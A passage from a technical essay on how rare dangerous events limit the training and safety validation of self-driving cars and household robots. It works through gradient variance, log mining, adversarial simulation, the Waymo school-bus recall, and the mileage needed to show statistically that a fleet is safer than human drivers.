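Their theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that normal samples contribute nothing on average, $\mathbb E[Y\,\mathbb 1_A(X)]=0$, which makes both estimates correct on average. The second is that adjustments are about as large for critical samples as for others, or $\mathbb E[Y_k^2\,\mathbb 1_B(X)]=\mathbb E[Y_k^2]\,P(B)$ for each component $k$ of the gradient. Writing $\mu_k$ for the true gradient, it follows that

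$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_k)=\frac{P(B)\,\mathbb E[Y_k^2]-\mu_k^2}{n}\;\le\;\frac{P(B)\left(\mathbb E[Y_k^2]-\mu_k^2\right)}{n}=10^{-r}\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\mu_k)$$

The variance of the ordinary estimate is therefore at least $10^r$ times that of the estimate from critical samples alone.

If one sample in a million is critical ($r=6$), the chance that a batch of 1,000 contains any critical samples is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of batches, every adjustment is noise with respect to safety. The variance is a million times larger than necessary, so the typical error is a thousand times larger.

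The variance doubles when an event becomes half as common. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity because they measure rarity, $r$, on a logarithmic scale, where $10^r = 1/P(B)$.

Ignoring the normal samples removes noise and saves a great deal of computing, but it produces no new critical events, so developers still have to find them. Suppose every critical sample leads to the same adjustment. With 1,000 samples and $r=6$, even the filtered estimate has a typical error about 32 times as large as the gradient. Reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient takes about 100 critical events, which means collecting about 100 million samples. Without the filter, it would take about 100 trillion.

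### Where the assumptions hold

The first assumption suits a different kind of training from that used for most driving policies. Liu and Feng developed it for networks that control simulated cars and try to crash them into the car under test. A minute in which everyone stays in their lane contains almost no information about how to cause a crash, so the computer can skip it.

A policy that imitates drivers learns to keep to its lane from normal driving. If its developers dropped those samples at the start of training, it would never learn to drive. The assumption that normal samples contribute nothing to the gradient doesn't become true later either. When training has reached the best average score, the total gradient is zero, so the gradients from the normal and critical samples must be equal in size and opposite in direction. If the gradient from the critical samples isn't zero at that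 point, the network performs worse on them in exchange for performing better on the normal ones. Liu and Feng accept that the assumption need not hold exactly, provided the normal samples contribute far less than the critical ones.

The second assumption is most plausible early in training, as the paper points out, because a network that starts from random numbers is about equally wrong about everything. Later, the network handles ordinary driving well but still makes large errors on unusual scenes, and those errors lead to larger adjustments. If the squared adjustment for critical samples is 100 times the average, the penalty for $r=6$ drops from a factor of a million to roughly 10,000. That is still a heavy penalty, but the theorem's figure applies to the beginning of training and probably overstates the problem after that.

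### Triggers and shadow mode

Carmakers already use triggers such as hard braking to decide which clips to save. Shadow mode looks for disagreement instead. While a person drives, the policy runs in the background without controlling the car, and the computer saves a clip whenever

$$\lVert a_t-\pi_\theta(o_t)\rVert>\kappa$$

where $a_t$ is what the driver did, $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is what the policy would have done and $\kappa$ is a threshold. Engineers then review the clips, correct the labels, train the policy again and send the new version to the cars. Liu and Feng credit Tesla with the idea but note that the literature gives no details of how it works in practice.

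Engineers don't have to guess in advance what a dangerous event will look like, which is an advantage over fixed rules. But because dangerous events are so rare, almost any trigger will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a dangerous event happens once in a million miles, and the trigger catches nine out of ten but also fires on a harmless moment once every 1,000 miles. Over ten million miles, it will save recordings of 9 dangerous events and 10,000 harmless moments.

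Shadow mode also can't find mistakes that the driver and the policy share. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including a Waymo car, passed the same stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. If people were driving the other five, and those cars had been running a policy in shadow mode that would also have passed the bus, the policy's choice would have matched each driver's and the cars' computers would have saved no data.

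Developers of driverless cars can't compare the software's decisions with those of a human driver in the car, but they can look for rare events using other signals, such as the car's requests for remote help. They can also run a larger, slower model over the recordings afterwards and look for places where that model would have driven differently.

### Searching the logs for rare scenes

A dataset from Waymo shows how few unusual scenes a fleet records. To build it, Xu, Lin and colleagues (*WOD-E2E*, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of the company's driving logs. Software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in the logs, so the researchers could write rules to pick out difficult scenes. They also used multimodal language models in the search. They sorted the scenes into 11 categories, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, debris on the road, scenes chosen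 by hand and scenes that fitted no other category. The rules and models selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, leaving some 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the original logs.

The released dataset holds 4,021 clips of rare scenes, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Xu and colleagues say it is about 12 hours long, but 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each add up to about 22 hours.

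Its scenes are unusual, but most are far more common than crashes. About one mile in 3,100 contained such a scene ($r=3.5$). Liu and Feng's earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives the American crash rate as 1.9 per million miles, so average drivers would have had about 12 crashes in the distance that Xu and colleagues searched. The search also depends on labels from software. If the software fails to detect an object, no rule about that object will find the scene, and developers would particularly want such scenes. The human review shows how many of the selected scenes were ordinary, but not how many unusual ones the search missed.

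Xu and colleagues also changed how they score a policy. At a chosen moment in a clip, experts give each of three possible paths for the next five seconds a rating from 0 to 10, and at least one must score above 6. The policy's score depends on how close its path is to the highly rated ones. A policy that waits behind a parked van can therefore score as well as one that overtakes, if the experts rate both paths highly. But the test is still open-loop.

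### Staging events on a track

Developers can also stage a dangerous event with a foam car or a dummy child on a rail. The self-driving car's sensors, brakes and tyres are real, so the test avoids most of the gap between simulation and reality, and engineers can repeat the event until the policy handles it.

The number of variations soon becomes too large to stage on a track. A school-bus test with five approach speeds, four kinds of daylight, six patterns of flashing lights, five moments for the child to appear and three positions for the bus takes 1,800 runs to cover every combination. At ten minutes each, that is 300 hours of track time for one kind of event.

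To stage a real event, developers also need to know what happened. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a girl on her way to school, leaving her with minor injuries. In the regulator's first account, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Land Line reports later NTSB findings that she got out of the fifth car in a queue at a junction and crossed between it and the car in front. Waymo had its own recordings, but another developer who staged the first account would have left out the queue, and a queue of cars near a school is a good reason to expect children in the road.

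Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a pedestrian, and estimates, using its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Staging the same event could measure any car's impact speed, but the estimate for a human driver also depends on assumptions about how quickly people react.

### Training simulated drivers to cause trouble

At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, a real car can drive among virtual ones. The car's software receives the positions of simulated vehicles as if they were on the track, so a virtual driver can run a red light in front of it without endangering anyone. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the virtual drivers to create dangerous situations like this often.

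The researchers began with virtual drivers that behave as people do in recorded traffic. They then trained a second network to decide when one of these drivers should do something hostile, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The network was trained to make the estimate of the test car's crash rate as precise as possible from a given number of runs. Most moments in traffic don't help with this, so the researchers deleted them from the training data and joined the critical moments that remained. The word "dense" refers to this condensed record.

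Since the virtual drivers misbehave far more often than real ones, the raw number of crashes is much too high. A correction called importance sampling brings it back down:

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of run $i$ in real traffic and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the virtual ones do so in one of every 10. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 1,000 test encounters produce 20 crashes, the estimate for real traffic is one crash in 50,000 encounters. It would take about a million natural encounters to see as many.

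Feng and colleagues report that their method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. The university's announcements give different figures within that range. University of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* has "a factor of one thousand" in its headline and a 99.99% reduction in the text, which would be a factor of 10,000.

These speedups apply to measuring a car's crash rate, not to making the car safer. The estimated rate also depends on $p$, the model of how people really drive. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be half the true rate. And if the test makes some kind of crash rarer than it is on the road, a single crash of that kind can get such a large weight that it dominates the estimate.

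In a later test, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) put a driving system through about 3,500 laps in a simulated Mcity, among other drivers whose behaviour varied at random. It estimates the system's crash rate at about one every 330 miles, some 1,600 times the average American rate, though the two rates may be based on different definitions of a crash. Several crashes happened at a small roundabout, where the car had the right of way and kept going when others failed to yield, a problem that recordings of drivers who always yield would not have revealed.

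### Learning from near misses

Training a car only on crashes is not enough to make it safer, as Liu and Feng explain in the 2022 version of their paper. The training gradient depends on comparing actions that ended badly with actions that ended well, and crash data contains only the first kind.

Crash records alone can't show whether one maneuver is more dangerous than another, because they leave out the dangerous encounters that ended without a crash. Suppose a car swerved in nine of ten crashes and braked in the other. If it also swerves in 90% of all dangerous encounters and brakes in 10%, the two maneuvers are equally dangerous. Swerving looks nine times as dangerous in the crash records only because the car swerves more often.

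Near misses are also much easier to find. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* quotes Liu as saying that they happen a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. If one sample in a million contains a crash ($r=6$), then one in a thousand contains a near miss ($r=3$). A batch of 1,000 samples would then have a 0.1% chance of containing at least one crash and a 63% chance of containing at least one near miss.

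The same announcement describes a *Nature Communications* study in which Liu's team trained a driving system on both crashes and near misses. The announcement reports a 90% improvement in safety performance in tests at Mcity, but doesn't specify how the team measured safety or which version of the system was the baseline. If the figure means 90% fewer crashes, that is a large gain, but the resulting crash rate still depends on the starting rate. A car that crashed every 330 miles would then crash every 3,300, while the average American drives over 500,000 miles between crashes.

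If a simulated opponent is so aggressive that no driver could avoid it, the car learns nothing from being hit. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) therefore trains the car and its opponent in turn and keeps their abilities close, so that the opponent creates near misses and the car practises escaping them.

### Waymo and the school buses

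Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that these methods can fall short even for a well-known danger. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. By then, Blad reports, Austin's school district had counted 23 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's had counted nine since May 2025. If "thousands" means 3,000, that is roughly one recorded violation per 2,000 encounters, though only buses with cameras can record violations.

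An update introduced the fault, causing some cars to classify themselves as blocking a bus and drive on. The affected software ran from the 20 August 2025 release to the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Liu calls this the "seesaw problem", in which training away one fault brings back another or creates a new one. Developers usually guard against it by testing every new version on all the situations that earlier versions handled, but this would catch the bus fault only if the tests included a bus that stayed stopped for long enough.

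The public evidence of the fault came from outside the company. Cameras on the buses filmed the cars, and the districts passed the recordings to the police. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* says that a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September prompted the federal investigation. Many common triggers would have missed these events because the cars didn't brake hard or hit anything, and had no driver to take over. A rule that flagged a car moving past an extended stop arm would have caught them, provided the software had recognised the arm.

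Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November to say that it had updated the software. The district's reply listed 19 violations, five of them after that letter. Waymo finished the update on 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five violations may still have had the old version, but the district's count had reached 23 by 23 January.

| Period in Austin | Violations | Approximate school weeks | Violations per week |
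|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 5 November 2025 to 23 January 2026 | 9 | 8 | 1.1 |

The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were so few events and there are no public figures for how many buses the cars met in each period. Nothing in the table suggests that the November update fixed the problem.

Waymo also gathered more data. Lung and Carlson report that it met the district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Data on lights would help a car recognise a bus that is loading children, but Waymo's recall report had attributed the problem to a decision the car made after it had begun to yield, so there may have been two faults. When the car asked a remote worker about a bus's signals on 12 January, the morning was clear, the red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Either the software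 could not tell that the signals were active, or its confidence was too low for it to act without help.

The regulator is investigating 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall worked and, Reuters reports, what caused the incidents that followed the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March 2026. That deserves some weight, because at one violation a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 20 between the end of March and early November, even leaving out the summer holidays. Either the cars improved a good deal after January or fewer violations now lead to citations. Waymo has not published what it changed in that time.

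Peña also says that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. That could be true, since other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, but nobody can check until Waymo publishes violations per encounter for both its cars and human drivers.

The Austin district twice asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school, a remedy that required no data. Liu and Feng also list reducing the number of dangerous events as a way around the curse of rarity, along with defensive driving rules and roadside sensors that warn cars of what they can't see. Restricting driving hours narrows the operational design domain and costs a company fares, but it works immediately.

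### Why household robots are worse placed

A developer of self-driving cars can list many dangerous events before its first car goes on the road. Police, insurers and regulators keep records of crashes, and school buses have cameras to record drivers who illegally pass them while they are stopped, an offense in every American state. Developers of household robots have no equivalent records. American hospitals contribute to a national sample of injuries from consumer products, from which a developer might learn that kitchen knives often cut people. But the sample describes how people hurt themselves, and a robot may hurt them in ways that no person would.

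There is also no agreed list of dangerous situations in the home. The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, covers hazards of the machine, such as its battery, shape and movements. It does not list kinds of scene to search for in recordings, like those Xu and colleagues used.

Near misses are harder to define in a home than on the road. On the road, engineers can divide the distance to an obstacle by the car's closing speed to get the time left before a collision. A car 20 metres from a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second has two seconds left. A program can search millions of hours of driving for moments when that time falls below a chosen limit. In a home, a robot might put a tea towel on a hob that is still warm, or wipe a child's plate with a cloth that has touched peanuts. Neither mistake involves a near collision, and any harm comes later, perhaps when the robot's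 cameras are pointing elsewhere.

Small fleets make all of this slower. If an event happens once in a million hours of operation, 1,000 household robots working five hours a day would encounter it about twice a year. The 3,067 cars in Waymo's recall would encounter an equally rare event about 11 times a year if each drove ten hours a day. Robot developers don't need a test track to stage many household dangers, so they can do it cheaply, for example by placing a rubber hand on a chopping board. They have more difficulty knowing which dangers to stage.

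### Whether general knowledge can replace rare data

People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and most never practise for a falling scooter. Liu and Feng therefore suggest that a machine with enough general knowledge might not need thousands of examples of each danger. Pretraining on the web exposes a network to text about school buses, floods and escaped cattle, and the network could use this information in situations its driving data don't cover.

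Several developers are building driving models on this idea. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, announced in 2025, produces a short written chain of reasoning about the scene along with a planned path. Nvidia reported up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a similar model that produced only the path, and fewer close encounters in closed-loop simulation. These results are evidence that reasoning helps, but a 12% gain is much smaller than one would expect if general knowledge had made rare driving data unnecessary.

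Results on Waymo's dataset are also mixed. Xu and colleagues report that the best entries on its public leaderboard included multimodal language models, diffusion planners (which generate paths from noise) and more conventional vision networks. Developers of reasoning models still use rare scenes. *HERMES* (2026), which describes a driving model that draws on vision-language models, adds its own annotations of unusual hazards to Waymo's training and validation clips.

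In the school-bus case, a web-trained model could probably have answered the question that the remote worker got wrong, if it had received a clear picture and had time to reply. Knowing the law would probably have helped less with the fault that led to the recall, which was in prediction and in weighing one rule against another. Waymo also finds web-trained models too slow to drive alone, so some other part of the system still has to learn when and how hard to brake.

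General knowledge therefore seems most useful in situations that are new, for which developers have no examples. It helps less with rare events that depend on distances and fractions of a second.

### Training on too much danger

A policy that sees dangerous events far more often in training than on the road will expect them too often. If developers show the dangerous outcome $w$ times as often as it really occurs, a network that predicts it will learn

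$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the learned one. Suppose a car drifting towards the lane line on a motorway really cuts in one time in 1,000, and the developers show cut-ins 100 times too often. The network will put the chance at about 9%.

If a collision is 200 times as bad as braking hard for no reason, the car should brake hard only when the chance of a collision exceeds 0.5%. The true probability is below that threshold, so the car should slow down gently. But a car that acts on the learned probability, which is above it, will brake hard every time a neighbouring car drifts, and that can cause a crash behind it.

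Developers can undo the distortion by giving each repeated example a weight of $1/w$ in training, or by correcting the network's predictions afterwards. Liu and Feng's filtered estimate avoids the problem in a similar way, because it divides by the full number of samples, including those filtered out. If developers prefer a car that brakes too readily near children, they can assign a larger penalty to collisions with children when the car chooses its actions, and leave its estimate of the probability of those collisions unchanged.

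Test results need the same correction. Feng and colleagues can convert crashes among hostile virtual drivers into a rate for real traffic because they know how much more often each hostile move occurs in the test than on real roads. Xu and colleagues chose scenes by rules and human judgement, so the probability of selecting each scene is unknown. Scores on their clips can be used to rank policies, but not to estimate harm per mile.

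## How many miles or trials are needed to show that a system is safe

Ordinary driving can be used to estimate harm per mile, unlike a set of chosen clips, because nobody picked the situations in advance. But serious harm is so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record is strong evidence that the system is safe or unsafe.

### The zero-failure bound

The simplest case is a fleet that has never had the kind of failure in question, such as a fatal crash. If the chance of a failure is $p$ in every mile, the chance of driving $N$ miles without one is $(1-p)^N$. A clean record is convincing if a fleet with an unacceptable $p$ would have been unlikely to achieve it. For a confidence level $C$, that chance has to be as small as $1-C$, which gives

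$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence and with a small $p$, this is almost exactly $3/p$.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, applied the formula to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

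Most fleets that are somewhat safer than human drivers would fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, a fleet half as deadly would have a 22% chance, and a fleet a tenth as deadly would have a 74% chance.

If one death occurs, the fleet has to drive further. If $x=Np$ is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the chance of at most one death is $e^{-x}(1+x)$, which falls to 5% at $x=4.74$, or 435 million miles. With two deaths, the requirement rises to 578 million miles.

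Developers also have to decide before testing how many deaths the test allows. Suppose a developer plans to stop at 275 million miles, but continues to 435 million if there has been exactly one death. A fleet no safer than human drivers then has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of those two points, rather than the 5% chance it would have in a test of one fixed length.

### Why injuries can be judged sooner than deaths

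Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet can produce evidence about them in about a seventieth of the distance. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the miles needed for more demanding questions than the zero-failure test:

| What the miles have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
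| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row accepts a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement.

The number of miles needed depends as much on the size of the improvement as on how common the harm is. A fleet that caused 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would need to drive 215 billion miles to show it, while one that caused 80% fewer would probably need about 580 million.

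Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when they wrote. Its successor, Waymo, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo can cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would take about 55 years.

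### Waymo's record

Waymo's September 2026 safety data compare how often its cars crashed over those 271.3 million miles with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same five cities. They include every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo car in traffic, whoever was at fault. The ranges below come from the published counts and rates, and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

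| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. A few extra crashes would change the serious-injury figure more than the other figures. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks it "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

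In a news post, Waymo (2026) calls its data "unequivocal" and claims that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries. That number is the expected number of injury crashes minus the actual number, so it is a best estimate of crashes avoided, not a minimum number of people. It depends on the human benchmark being accurate.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant. A rough calculation supports this. Police data from the areas where Waymo operated in 2021–2024 show that human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary streets. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the 271 million miles in Waymo's data. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona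 and Dallas, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Waymo's data don't cover Dallas, which leaves two. If there were no others, Waymo had a third of the expected number, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

This calculation uses 2.2 instead of Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 because the two rates count different things. When two cars collide, national statistics record one crash, but each car has been in a crash. According to Waymo's page, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a single fleet's crash rate with the first number makes the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

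### A count by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The institute then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual control, which left 736.

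Many of these crashes were too minor for a person to have reported. The researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%, and their injury-crash rate was 81% lower.

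The result depends heavily on that judgement. Including the crashes the researchers set aside as too minor, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But Waymo's rate would only match the human rate if the researchers had wrongly set aside about 139 of those 308 crashes. Errors on that scale are unlikely, because company reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the crashes judged too minor, compared with 68% of those judged clearly serious enough.

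In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, at 3.60 per million miles against 3.48. But Waymo's rate was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the earlier result was probably chance.

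Although Teoh and colleagues' count doesn't depend on Waymo's choice of benchmark, it relies on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

The two comparisons use very different estimates of how often people crash. The table gives human drivers' injury crashes, including fatal ones, per million miles. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police and raises its benchmark to account for them, so the last column multiplies that benchmark by 0.68 to undo the adjustment.

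| City | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, reported crashes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes account for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, the benchmarks still differ by more than a factor of three after allowing for them. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo used San Francisco County and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's method is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes per mile, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model. With the lower benchmark, raised to allow for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%.

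The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The 32% figure for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are in those comparisons.

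Roads and speeds are harder to match. Both comparisons leave out freeways. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes, but none of Waymo's, happened where the limit was above 45 mph. A car at 45 mph has over three times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph, so low speeds could explain some of Waymo's advantage in injuries. Busy city streets, however, would tend to give it more crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for either group, so researchers can't separate the two effects.

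Waymo's cars also often drive with nobody inside. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and those were less likely to injure anyone. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce harm, but a careful driver in a modern car is a higher standard. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared insurance claims over 25 million miles of its driving with those for human-driven cars. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than those for newer cars and 92% lower than those for all cars, so having newer vehicles explains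 little of its advantage.

Counting only the crashes that a car caused would make Waymo look even better. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they reviewed. But a car that brakes oddly can provoke a crash that is blamed on the driver behind. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. Counting every crash avoids the need to decide who was at fault.

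None of this evidence applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes serious enough to report for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for the remaining firms, but could not calculate crash rates because those companies don't publish enough mileage data. Crash counts alone can make a company look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it was also driving many more miles. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its monthly mileage, broken down by place and by whether anyone was supervising the car. This would add little work, since the companies already have the figures.

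### What the sums assume

Some people think the evidence is already strong enough to act on. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a neurosurgeon who likens driverless cars to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. He also quotes someone who co-wrote a book on automated driving, who replies that so many deaths would have halted a drug trial. This objection leaves out the comparison that matters in a drug trial, which is whether more people die with the treatment than without it. The neurosurgeon's analogy has a different weakness, because a drug stays the same during and after its trial, while developers keep changing their cars' software and where the cars drive.

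The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's conclusions assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. For example, the miles a fleet drives in cities without snow are not evidence of how it drives on snow.

The formulas also assume that each mile is a separate test, but cars that run the same software can all fail for the same reason. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone on a California freeway, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026). If failures always came in threes, 30 of them would tell us only as much about the failure rate as 10 independent ones, and the margin of error would be about 70% wider than the usual formula suggests.

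### How much old miles count after an update

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the data by release would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. This is a sensible way to measure the programme's overall record so far, but it doesn't show that the newest release is safe.

One way to use old miles is to give them a reduced weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

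$$N_{\text{effective}}=N_{\text{new}}+w\,N_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles on old software and 10 million on a new release, all without a death. If the old miles count fully as evidence about the new release, its death rate is below 1.4 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. If they count for half, the limit is 2.7, and if they don't count at all, it is 30. We can't tell from the data which weight is right until the new release has driven a long way.

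Engineers can do better if they know what the update changed. If the new software drives differently in a fraction $f$ of miles, its failure rate is

$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-f)\,p_{\text{old}}+f\,q$$

where $q$ is the failure rate in the changed miles and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the old failure rate in the rest. Suppose the update affects 1% of miles, and the developer wants it to add no more than one death per 100 million miles. Then $q$ has to be below one per million, which takes 3 million flawless miles of the changed kind. Ordinary driving would take 300 million miles to produce them, so the old record saves nothing on the road. But a developer could run those 3 million miles on a track or in simulation, if the simulator is realistic enough.

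This only works if engineers know everything that the update affects, and Waymo's school-bus fault shows how hard that is.

A large fleet can at least discover some problems quickly. The software with the school-bus fault was in use for about 11 weeks. At its 2026 pace, Waymo would drive about 42 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have about 160 injury crashes over that distance, nine serious ones and one fatal one. If a release made injuries as common as they are with human drivers, the increase would stand out in crash statistics within days of the release reaching the whole fleet. If a release made deaths as common, the increase might not stand out. Illegal passes of school buses would not appear in those statistics unless somebody got hurt.

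### Moving to a new city

Waymo's record in one city is useful evidence about the next, because the company has now expanded to new cities several times. Across five cities, its reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The reduction in a sixth city with similar roads and weather would probably fall in or near that range. In Detroit in January it might not, since none of the five cities has much snow.

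In a new city, evidence builds up faster for injury crashes than for serious-injury crashes, which are rarer. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and had about seven injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected from human drivers. That difference is already convincing if Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is sound. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, but only two would have been expected from human drivers, and a fleet no safer than people would have a 15% chance of also having none.

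### Trials with robots

The same formula applies to a robot arm, with trials in place of miles. If a robot puts away 50 mugs without dropping one, its true failure rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/50}=5.8\%$$

at 95% confidence. After ten flawless trials, the limit is 26%. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 flawless trials, and less than 0.1% takes 2,995.

Household use can require more than that. A robot that handles 100 breakable objects a day handles 36,500 a year. To show that it will break fewer than one a year, its developer would need about 109,000 trials without a breakage. At two minutes each, that is about 3,600 hours of testing, which is feasible with 20 robots. But the trials would have to cover the range of kitchens and objects the robot will encounter, because repeated trials with mugs on the same table reveal little about how it will perform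 elsewhere.

Researchers more often want to know which of two policies is better, and finding out also takes more trials than most of them run. If one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 80%, then with 50 trials each, the measured difference has a margin of error of 17 percentage points. Detecting the 10-point difference reliably takes about 290 trials of each policy.

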